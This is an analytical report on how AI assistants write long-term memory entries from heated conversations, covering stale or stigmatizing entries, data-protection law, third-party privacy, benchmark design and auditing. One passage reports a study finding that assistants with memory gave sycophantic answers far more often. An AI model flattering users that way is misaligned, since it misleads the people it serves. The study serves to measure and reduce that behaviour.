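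Patients who notice an error often don't try to get it corrected. About half of the mental health patients in the Swedish and Norwegian surveys had found mistakes. In Norway, 55% of those who had noticed an error or omission did nothing, as did about 41% in Sweden. Fixing a memory entry takes a few clicks, which should help, but many users will probably still leave entries they know to be wrong.

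Some clinicians have responded to open records by keeping a private "shadow record" outside the official system, according to research that Bärkås and colleagues cite. Similarly, if a memory summary omits information the assistant uses, the user can't see everything that is recorded about them.

### How a note influences its next reader

Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018), in *Do Words Matter?*, tested how the wording of a medical record affects its next readers. They randomly gave 413 medical students and trainee doctors one of two notes about the same fictional patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, which causes episodes of severe pain. One note used neutral language and the other stigmatizing language.

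Readers of the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes towards the man, averaging 20.6 against 25.6 on a scale from 7 to 35. The trainee doctors among them also answered questions about treatment and chose less intensive pain relief, averaging 5.56 against 6.22 on a scale from 2 to 7. CPSO, the medical regulator in Ontario, reported that even readers who recognized the language as stigmatizing tended to think worse of the patient and treat his pain less aggressively.

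*Beyond Words*, a proposal for teaching medical students about language, contrasts a patient "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The second wording can sound as if the writer doubts him. Entries that begin "User said" therefore need care, particularly when the user has reported violence. "User claims that he hit her" would be much worse than "User reported that he hit her". Language models may be less sensitive to this than doctors, since a plain attribution barely changed most models' decisions in Kwon's access test. But the user will also read the entry and may feel that the assistant doesn't believe her.

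The comparison with medicine has limits. A doctor writes a note after examining someone and often has a legal duty to keep it, because the next doctor may need it. An assistant's entries are mainly for convenience and can usually be deleted without putting anyone's treatment at risk. Patients may also be more hurt by a doctor's opinion than by a program's. Goddu and colleagues tested human readers with one fictional patient, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to a model that reads "User has low self-worth". Still, a bad label did affect the next reader, even when that reader was aware of the problem, so it's safer to fix the wording than to count on a careful reader.

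### A review message

Suppose the system followed the timetable for the 1 a.m. chat. By Monday 11 May, the sister's visit and the plan to quit have expired, and three notes remain. The assistant could then show this once, inside the app:

"There are three notes from your chat on 3 May. You can read, change or delete them, or leave them for now."

The assistant doesn't name the sister in the message, because the user asked it not to mention her and because someone else might see the screen. The date identifies the night without describing it. The assistant calls the entries "notes" because the word sounds less grand than "memories" and implies less knowledge than "what I know about you". It doesn't ask how the user feels now, since answering would mean going back over the quarrel. The last option lets the user ignore the message without approving anything. If she ignores it, the notes expire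 as planned and the assistant doesn't remind her.

If she opens the page, she could see the following:

| Line on the page | Details | Options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You had a quarrel with your sister, who was visiting." | 3 May; expires 17 May | Change, delete |
| "Don't bring up your sister unless you do." | You asked for this on 3 May | Change, lift |
| "A remark about a family member." | 3 May; not in use; expires 2 June | Show, delete |

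The third line stands for "My sister is poison and I'm done with her for good", which is still in the holding store. The page should list it, because a hidden collection of people's harshest remarks would be hard to defend. But the user shouldn't have to reread the remark to delete it. The page has no "keep" button because one would invite her to reaffirm something she said in anger. If she replaces the line with "My sister and I no longer speak", the system can store that as her considered view, in her own words.

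Listing a safety note from the same night could distress her or reveal the note to someone who shares her device, but leaving it out without comment would make the page misleading. The company could instead explain on the page that it may keep short-lived safety records and tell her how to request a copy.

### Accuracy, correction and erasure in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some of this a legal duty. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to correction, and Article 17 gives them a right to erasure in certain circumstances. Article 18 lets someone who disputes an entry's accuracy restrict its use while the company checks it. A memory system can meet this last duty by not using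 an entry as soon as the user says it's wrong.

The UK kept these provisions after it left the EU. Guidance from its regulator, the ICO, explains that a record that someone lives in London becomes inaccurate when they move to Manchester, but a record that they once lived in London remains accurate. Similarly, "User lives with sister" is inaccurate once a user who was only visiting has left, while "On 3 May, user said she was done with her sister" remains accurate after they make up.

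The ICO says that a recorded opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person disagrees with it or it later proves wrong, but the record must make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. The entry "User has low self-worth" does neither. A model's inference might not count as an opinion, since the ICO treats a credit score as the product of statistics. In that case, the company would have to ensure that the underlying data were accurate and adequate. One late-night chat is thin evidence for a claim about someone's character, so the entry looks hard to defend either way.

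Labelling an inference properly would solve the legal problem more easily than the practical one. If the entry said "Inferred by software from one chat on 3 May: low self-worth", the user might struggle to insist on a correction. The ICO recommends noting a person's objection to an opinion and their reasons. This makes sense in medicine, where an old misdiagnosis can explain why a patient received a certain treatment. An assistant has no comparable reason to keep a disputed guess about someone's personality, so it should delete the guess.

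People can correct an inference only if they can see it. Open Rights Group's *ICO consultation on Right of Access Guidance* argues that people need access to software-generated opinions and inferences to exercise their rights of correction and erasure. If a user sees and edits only a partial summary, the wrong inference may remain stored elsewhere. She could formally request her data, but few people will do that over an entry about a quarrel.

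Corrections may also need to extend beyond the disputed entry. When the regulator orders a company to correct or erase inaccurate data, the UK legislation reproduced by Better Regulation allows it to extend the order to opinions that appear to be based on that data. A memory system should do the same without being ordered to. If the user deletes "User is estranged from sister", the system should also delete any entry it derived from that one, such as "User has no close family".

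### The sister's side

The user can review what the assistant has stored about her sister, but the sister can't. Garimella found 703 ChatGPT entries about identifiable people other than the user, and they came from 205 of the 766 users, or more than one in four. The people described had no way of knowing that the entries existed.

European regulators considered a similar problem with email. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) describes a case in which Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyse their messages, and Alice writes to Bob about Carol, who has not agreed to this. A group of EU data protection authorities said that the GDPR must also protect people like Carol, and the EU's data protection supervisor proposed a rule that processing based on users' consent must not harm the rights of other people the messages concern.

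That principle is difficult to turn into a right the sister can use. The company may know her only as "user's sister", so it can't easily find the entries if she asks for them. If it did find them, it would have to disclose part of a private conversation in which the user called her poison. And if the person asking were a violent partner, telling him what the user had said could put the user in danger.

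User review isn't enough when an entry describes someone else, because the user can confirm what she said but not that it was fair. She may not think of the entry as another person's data. One participant in Xu and colleagues' study noted that a label such as "personal identifying" information encourages people to think only of themselves.

The system therefore protects the sister best by limiting what it writes in the entry. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper about AI imitations of real people, removed third parties' names from the conversations it used, but warns that this can limit what a system can recall. "User's sister" is usually specific enough for an assistant, unless the user has more than one. The entry should also contain only what the assistant needs to help the user. To plan a safe dinner, for example, the assistant may need to know about the sister's nut allergy, but it doesn't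 need a stored opinion of her character. The allergy is private too, but the user could reasonably choose to keep it in memory.

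## Testing a policy for writing memories

Most of the evidence for these rules comes from research on related questions, such as how models store facts about jobs or how long students stay angry. A company that adopts the rules should test them on heated conversations, because they could still leave "User is estranged from sister" in memory long after an argument. No published benchmark appears to test this, so the company would have to build its own test, though it can reuse most of the parts from existing work.

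### What to measure

A policy can produce false lasting entries, and it can lose lasting facts. A lasting fact is lost if it came up in a heated conversation and is still true, but isn't in memory when the assistant needs it. For example, the sisters may really have stopped speaking, and the assistant suggests the sister as a bridesmaid. Each error has a rate:

false entry rate = false lasting entries / statements that no longer hold

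loss rate = lost lasting facts / statements that still hold

Neither rate means much alone, because an assistant that stores nothing has a false entry rate of zero. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems on long invented conversations in which the assistant sometimes mentioned a false detail about the user that the user didn't confirm. The paper measured how many of the facts worth keeping each system stored, and how many of the false details it ignored.

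| System | Facts stored (about 160,000 tokens) | False details ignored | Facts stored (about 1 million tokens) | False details ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemOS | 74% | 45% | 82% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 57% | 3% | 88% |
| Memobase | 15% | 81% | 6% | 85% |

On the longest conversations, Mem0 scored among the best at ignoring false details, but it stored almost nothing. The false details came from the assistant, not an angry user, so the percentages don't apply to heated conversations, though there is probably still a trade-off between keeping out false details and storing true ones.

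Testers have to decide what an entry means before they can count false lasting entries, because a dated record of a remark made during a quarrel stays true after the quarrel ends. A fair method is to show a reader only the entry, ask what they conclude from it about the user today, and compare their answer with the user's own account.

A test also has to measure whether memory makes later answers worse, by making the same request with and without it. Checking the entries alone can't show this, because a carefully dated entry can still lead to a stiff wedding note, and a false entry does no harm if the assistant never uses it. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that agents with memory gave sycophantic answers in roughly 37.5–44.9% of cases, compared with 19.3% without it. Memory therefore added 18 to 26 percentage points, and without the comparison, a test would have attributed all the sycophantic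 answers to memory. It also helps to test a memory containing only what the user confirms is still true, since some memory should improve answers.

Memory may harm the tone of an answer even when the facts are right. A wedding note, for example, could contain no factual error and still sound colder than the notes to the aunts. *OP-Bench* (2026) compared the wording of answers and found more agreement and more softening phrases when the model had memory, whatever the invented user's background.

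Whoever judges the answers shouldn't see the memory. For *Keep It InMind* (2026), experts checked 100 decisions by GPT-5-mini about whether an answer had used a stored fact. The model was right 85 times. In all 15 mistakes, it decided that the answer had used the fact when it hadn't, for example when the answer contained a general safety warning. Hiding the context from the model raised its accuracy to 91%. Similarly, a judge who has read "estranged from sister" may find coldness in an ordinary note.

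### What each mistake costs

Suppose users make 1,000 statements in heated conversations, and 200 of those statements are still true a month later. An assistant that stores all 1,000 will have 800 false entries in its memory by then. Storing none would avoid those errors but lose the 200 true statements.

A third assistant waits for the user to repeat the statement calmly. Suppose users do this for 60% of the statements that last and 5% of those that lapse. The assistant then stores 120 lasting facts and loses 80, and it creates 40 false entries. If a false entry costs 1 and a lost fact costs c, the totals are:

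| Policy | False lasting entries | Lost lasting facts | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store everything | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Store nothing | 0 | 200 | 200c |
| Wait for a calm restatement | 40 | 80 | 40 + 80c |

Waiting beats storing nothing when 40 + 80c < 200c, or c > 1/3. It beats storing everything when 40 + 80c < 800, or c < 9.5. So waiting is the best of the three when a loss is between a third and nine and a half times as bad as a false entry.

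The limits come from comparing the average loss from each choice. If a statement has probability p of still being true, the average loss is cp for leaving it out and 1 − p for storing it, so storing is better when p > 1/(1 + c). Before any restatement, p is 20%. Waiting separates the 160 statements that users repeated, 75% of which were still true, from the 840 that they didn't, about 9.5% of which were still true. Storing the repeated statements is better when c is above 1/3, and storing the others is better only when c is above 9.5.

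For a grudge, c is probably low, because having to explain a real break again usually does less harm than having the assistant act on one that never happened. With c at 0.5, the total harm is 80 for waiting, 100 for storing nothing and 800 for storing everything. c would be higher if the relative had been violent, because an assistant with no memory of this might suggest inviting him.

For a medical fact, c can be very high. Suppose a user who has allowed the assistant to store health information writes, "That idiot nearly gave me penicillin, and I'm allergic!" Forgetting the allergy could be dangerous, while a mistaken entry would mostly cause needless caution. With c at 50, the total harm is still 800 if the assistant stores everything, but 4,040 if it waits. Allergies are also much more likely than grudges to last. If 95% of such statements still held a month later, storing them immediately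 would do less harm than waiting whenever a loss was more than an eighth as bad as a false entry.

The value of c depends on more than a statement's subject. "I'm never taking those pills again" is also about health, but if the assistant stores it as "User takes no medication", it could later miss a dangerous drug interaction, so here the false entry is the worse mistake. A company should therefore calculate the harm from mistakes separately for each kind of statement and report results for several values of c, since no experiment can settle how bad a mistake is.

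All the numbers in the example are invented. The most important one to measure is how often people calmly repeat something that is still true. If they did so 20% of the time instead of 60%, waiting would be best only for c between 1 and 4.75. The calculation also includes no penalty for a fact entering memory three weeks late, so it slightly overstates the benefit of waiting.

### Building the test set

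The test has to show how a user's anger changes what the assistant saves, and whether an angry remark is still true weeks later. Scripted conversations are better for showing the effect of anger, because the writers can hold everything else constant. But the writers also decide what happens afterward, such as whether two sisters make up after a fight, so scripts can't show how often people stand by their angry remarks. To measure that, researchers need real conversations and have to ask the users later whether their remarks are still true.

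The scripted part of the test gives the system the same facts twice, once in an angry conversation and once in a calm one. The angry version could be the 1 a.m. chat, and the calm one might include "My sister and I argued tonight. She's staying until Friday, and I don't plan to see her after that." Both versions should produce the same entry about the visit. If only the entry from the angry version omits Friday, the system is discarding facts because of their tone. Some pairs should include a report of violence, such as "He hit me again tonight", which the system should store with full confidence both times.

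Min and colleagues also varied users' tone in their simulations. The assistant gave upset users advice in 65% of its turns, compared with 69–73% for users with other tones, so tone alone can change how an assistant behaves. To check that the simulated users were believable, they asked reviewers to judge messages without knowing which were real. The reviewers judged 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones faithful to the person described.

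Each conversation then needs several continuations:

| What happens later | What the assistant should do |
| --- | --- |
| She mentions a pleasant dinner with her sister while asking for a recipe | Drop or update any entry about a break |
| She calmly says that they no longer speak | Store that, in the calm wording |
| She never mentions her sister again | Let the angry remark expire |
| She says "we're fine" but avoids every family event | Leave the question open |

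The last continuation resembles what Min and colleagues call a decoy, in which a user claims to have recovered but still shows signs of distress. The user should mention the dinner in passing, as people usually do with such things. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this by having a simulated user ask for help with car insurance and only incidentally reveal that the car was new. With two tones and four continuations, each set of facts yields eight conversations. Each conversation should end with the same requests, including the wedding notes and something unrelated, such as a spreadsheet formula.

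For the real conversations, volunteers use an assistant normally for a few months and agree to share their chats. A month after a heated conversation, the researchers give each volunteer a list of plain statements from it, such as "You don't intend to see your sister again." They ask whether each statement is true now and whether the volunteer would want an assistant to know it, since people can object to an assistant remembering something true. The list should include statements the system didn't store, so that the researchers can count those it should have. Asking again after three months would catch quarrels that have flared up or ended since.

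Only the user can supply these labels, because an outside annotator can't tell from the transcript whether a user who typed "I'm done with her for good" meant it.

The list may remind people of something painful, so they should be able to skip any statement. Some people will drop out, and those whose families have broken up may be the least willing to answer. Statements like "I don't see the point of going on" need a separate study run with clinicians.

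The test also takes a lot of volunteers. If the rates in the cost example were real, 800 lapsed statements would give a false entry rate of 5%, with a margin of about 1.5 percentage points, and 200 lasting statements would give a loss rate of 40%, with a margin of about 7 points. The true margins would be wider because each volunteer would contribute many statements.

### What existing tests cover

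The closest existing test is LifecycleBench, which Mullick and Tüzün built to check whether memory systems can tell current facts from outdated ones. It has 516 questions about 40 invented people, each with about 35 conversations spread over 18 simulated months. More than half the questions cover problems that also come up in the 1 a.m. chat.

| What the questions test | Number | Nearest case in the example |
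| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed preferences | 75 | She lifts "Never mention her again" |
| Expired events | 75 | Her sister's visit ends on Friday |
| Contradictions between conversations | 45 | A pleasant dinner follows "I'm done with her" |
| Retracted statements | 40 | She writes that she isn't quitting after all |
| Plans versus completed actions | 40 | "I'm quitting my job tomorrow" |

The retraction questions show why a test has to cover both the stored material and the final answers. With MemoryOS, the material retrieved from memory passed the check 57% of the time, but only 7.5% of the final answers were correct. Its summaries were too general to contain specific errors. Fortunate Recall, the researchers' own system, passed the retrieval check only 5% of the time, yet 37.5% of its final answers were correct. It rarely suppressed the retracted plans, but the answering model sometimes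 received both a plan and its cancellation and inferred that the plan was off. A test of the retrieved material alone would have ranked the two systems in the wrong order.

Language models did all the grading in LifecycleBench. When a different model regraded the answers marked partly correct, the systems' scores rose by about 5 to 7 points, but their ranking stayed the same. The comparisons between systems are therefore more reliable than the individual scores.

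LifecycleBench doesn't test whether a system should have stored an angry remark. Its scripts specify what is true at each point, and its categories leave out passing moods. Its questions about plans rely on phrases such as "thinking about", which angry people tend not to use.

*LongMemEval* also tests whether a model handles updated facts and admits when it doesn't know something. But Mullick and Tüzün point out that its grading accepts an answer that mentions the old fact alongside the new one. That is reasonable for a question about someone's job, but a wedding note that welcomes the sister fails if it also mentions the quarrel.

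The benchmark *Locomo-Plus* (2026) can reward a model for reading too much into old distress. In one example, a person feels hollow after their boss shouts at them over a mistake. Weeks later, they describe redesigning a workflow so that the mistake can't happen again. To be marked correct, the model has to remember the distress and infer that lingering anxiety explains the caution. That may be true, but people also fix workflows because they are good at their jobs. A system tuned to do well on such cases would learn to keep a bad day in mind for weeks.

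*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether a model avoids using personal information that is irrelevant, repetitive, out of date, sensitive or explicitly removed. This is a useful test of how models use memories, but it starts after the memories have been written. The same is true of *PersistBench*, which supplies the memories ready-made. *MemEmo* does test how systems extract and update emotions, but its users are invented, so no one can ask them a month later whether they meant what they said.

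Mullick and Tüzün defend invented conversations by arguing that privacy makes real ones hard to collect and that, without a script, nobody can observe which facts have changed. AlpsBench, which *ZifaMem* (2026) uses, is a partial exception to the first point. It pairs real conversations between people and language models with memories that humans have verified. One of its tasks scores how well a model recognizes and responds to remembered emotional context. But verifying a memory against a conversation shows only that it matches what the person said then. Outside observers can't see whether the facts have changed since, but researchers can ask the users.

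### Policies that models learn but don't follow

Reading the policy, or asking the model to explain it, is much cheaper than checking thousands of entries. It could also be badly misleading.

In *AdaMem*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave a memory system written policies for what to keep from conversations with different people, such as a manager's final decisions. They tested it on five invented stories, each spanning ten weeks and involving six people. Every week, the system answered ten questions, received corrections and revised its policies. In one version, the corrections also included a direct statement of what the user wanted it to remember.

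With these direct statements, the match between the written policies and the user's wishes rose from 53.3% in the first week to 95.0% in the tenth. What the system stored improved much less:

| | Mem0, without a policy | AdaMem, with a learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept facts it should keep | 88.9% | 93.6% |
| Left out details it should leave out | 10.9% | 20.1% |

By the end, the policies were nearly right, but the system still stored about four-fifths of what it should have left out. When the system had to infer the user's wishes from corrections alone, even the policies were unreliable, and more of the substantive changes to them moved away from what the user wanted (46%) than toward it (37%).

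The unwanted details in this test were things like errands, so nobody knows whether models would do better or worse with angry remarks. If the same rates applied to the example with 1,000 statements, the system would create about 639 false entries and lose about 13 facts. Waiting would then do less harm unless losing a fact was at least nine times as bad as creating a false entry.

AdaMem's main score doesn't directly measure this weakness, because all the questions were about facts worth keeping. An unwanted entry lowered the score only if it got in the way of a useful one. Averaged over two models and both kinds of feedback, AdaMem answered 84.35% of questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for Mem0. A memory that contained only the right facts scored 96%.

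The study also shows that small tests can mislead. With one of the models and direct feedback, AdaMem's advantage over Mem0 was 9 points across five stories. On 20 new stories with the same set-up, the advantage shrank to 1.45 points, which was within the margin of error.

A company should therefore test the entries themselves, and use ordinary software to enforce whatever rules it can. For example, a program can block the release of a held remark until 10 May without relying on the model's judgement.

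### Learning from facts the system discarded

Once an assistant is in use, the company could adjust the policy according to which entries turn out to be useful. But it could rarely tell when the assistant needed a fact it had discarded. If the assistant never stored the user's break with their sister and later wrote the sister a warm note, the exchange would look ordinary in the assistant's records.

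*Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats deciding what to store as an "apple tasting" problem. The memory system learns whether a fact is useful only by storing it, just as a shopper learns whether an apple is good only by buying it. The feedback also takes time, since an unused entry may be useless or may still be needed later.

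The method estimates how likely a fact is to be useful, starting from other users' data and adjusting to the current user. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the system stores some facts of uncertain usefulness to find out whether they help. Storing a fact is worthwhile when it is likely enough to be useful, given how bad a needless entry would be compared with a missed fact. The same reasoning applies in the example comparing these two errors.

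The researchers tested this on invented conversations with limited storage, where each new entry replaced the oldest once memory was full. They measured how often a fact needed to answer the user's question was still stored. With room for 60 facts, the rate was 24.1% for their method and 17.4% for storing everything. With room for 500, the rates were 84.5% and 80.6%. When GPT-5-mini instead judged how useful each fact would be later, the rate with room for 500 was 47.3%, or 68.1% with more detailed instructions. Both are worse than storing everything, so a model told to keep only what matters may discard many facts that are needed later.

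This approach has two problems with heated conversations. It counts a fact as useful if the system later retrieves it and a model judges that it improves the answer, but neither step checks whether the fact is still true. If the assistant retrieves "User is estranged from sister" for the wedding notes, the false entry could count as a success. The approach would also give a score of 100% to a system that had unlimited storage and kept everything.

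The bonus for uncertainty is also hard to justify here. It makes sense to store a doubtful fact about someone's taste in films to see whether it helps, but doing the same with a doubtful remark about a sister means experimenting on the user's family relationships. Asking volunteers about statements the system didn't store provides the missing information without using those statements in the assistant's answers.

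### Warning signs in a live system

Even a good test can miss problems that appear only in use. An auditor with access to a company's records can look for these signs:

| Sign | What it may mean | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heated conversations produce more entries per 1,000 words than the same user's calm ones | The system mistakes strong feeling for importance | Entries matched to transcripts |
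| Undated entries use words like "estranged", "toxic", "always" or "low self-worth" | Summaries turn remarks into facts or traits | A text search of entries |
| "Estranged from sister" sits next to "lives with sister" | The summarizer has separated statements that belong together | Entries about the same person |
| Users delete or edit entries from heated conversations unusually often | Many of those entries are false | The log of edits |
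| Users write "we made up ages ago" or "stop bringing that up" | An old entry has affected an answer | Messages that follow answers based on memory |
| An old quarrel is in the prompt for a spreadsheet question | The system retrieves too much | The record of what each prompt contained |
| Users explain the same break or allergy again | The policy has lost a lasting fact | Repeated statements with no matching entry |

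Each sign can have an innocent explanation. People may say more about themselves when they are upset, which would produce more entries even under a good policy. Someone may repeat an allergy to be safe. The absence of complaints is also weak evidence that a policy works, because few people look at their memory page, and a user who gets a slightly cold wedding note has no reason to suspect a memory entry from May.

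The auditor should therefore also draw a random sample of entries from heated conversations at least a month old, and ask the users who agree to take part whether their entries are still true. If a quarter of 200 such entries were false, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

When a memory entry looks wrong, the auditor has to trace it to its source. Dash and colleagues did this for ChatGPT by using identifiers in users' exported data to match each entry to the message that triggered it. Some entries that seemed unsupported may have come from uploaded files, which the model judging the entries couldn't see. An auditor needs those files before concluding that an entry was made up.

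It also matters whether the user asked for the entry. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* describes a typo-tolerant search for phrases such as "save to memory" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. Looser matching picked up casual questions like "do you remember the news?", while stricter matching missed requests with obvious typos. An angry "Remember how she treated me" would need a human reader, because it could be an instruction to the assistant or just part of the complaint.

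Searching for heated conversations is itself intrusive. The company can run the search on its own systems and give the auditor only counts, unless users have consented to share the full text.

An outside auditor without access to the records can use test accounts. The auditor types the angry version of a script into some new accounts and the calm version into others, then waits long enough for any background synthesis to run. The auditor then reads the memory page, asks the assistant what it knows about the sister, and requests the wedding notes. On some accounts, the auditor should delete the entry and check a few days later whether it has come back. Each version needs perhaps 20 accounts, since the same conversation can produce different entries. ChatGPT and Claude both changed how they write memories in the summer of 2026, so the auditor should keep the scripts and rerun them after each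 such change.
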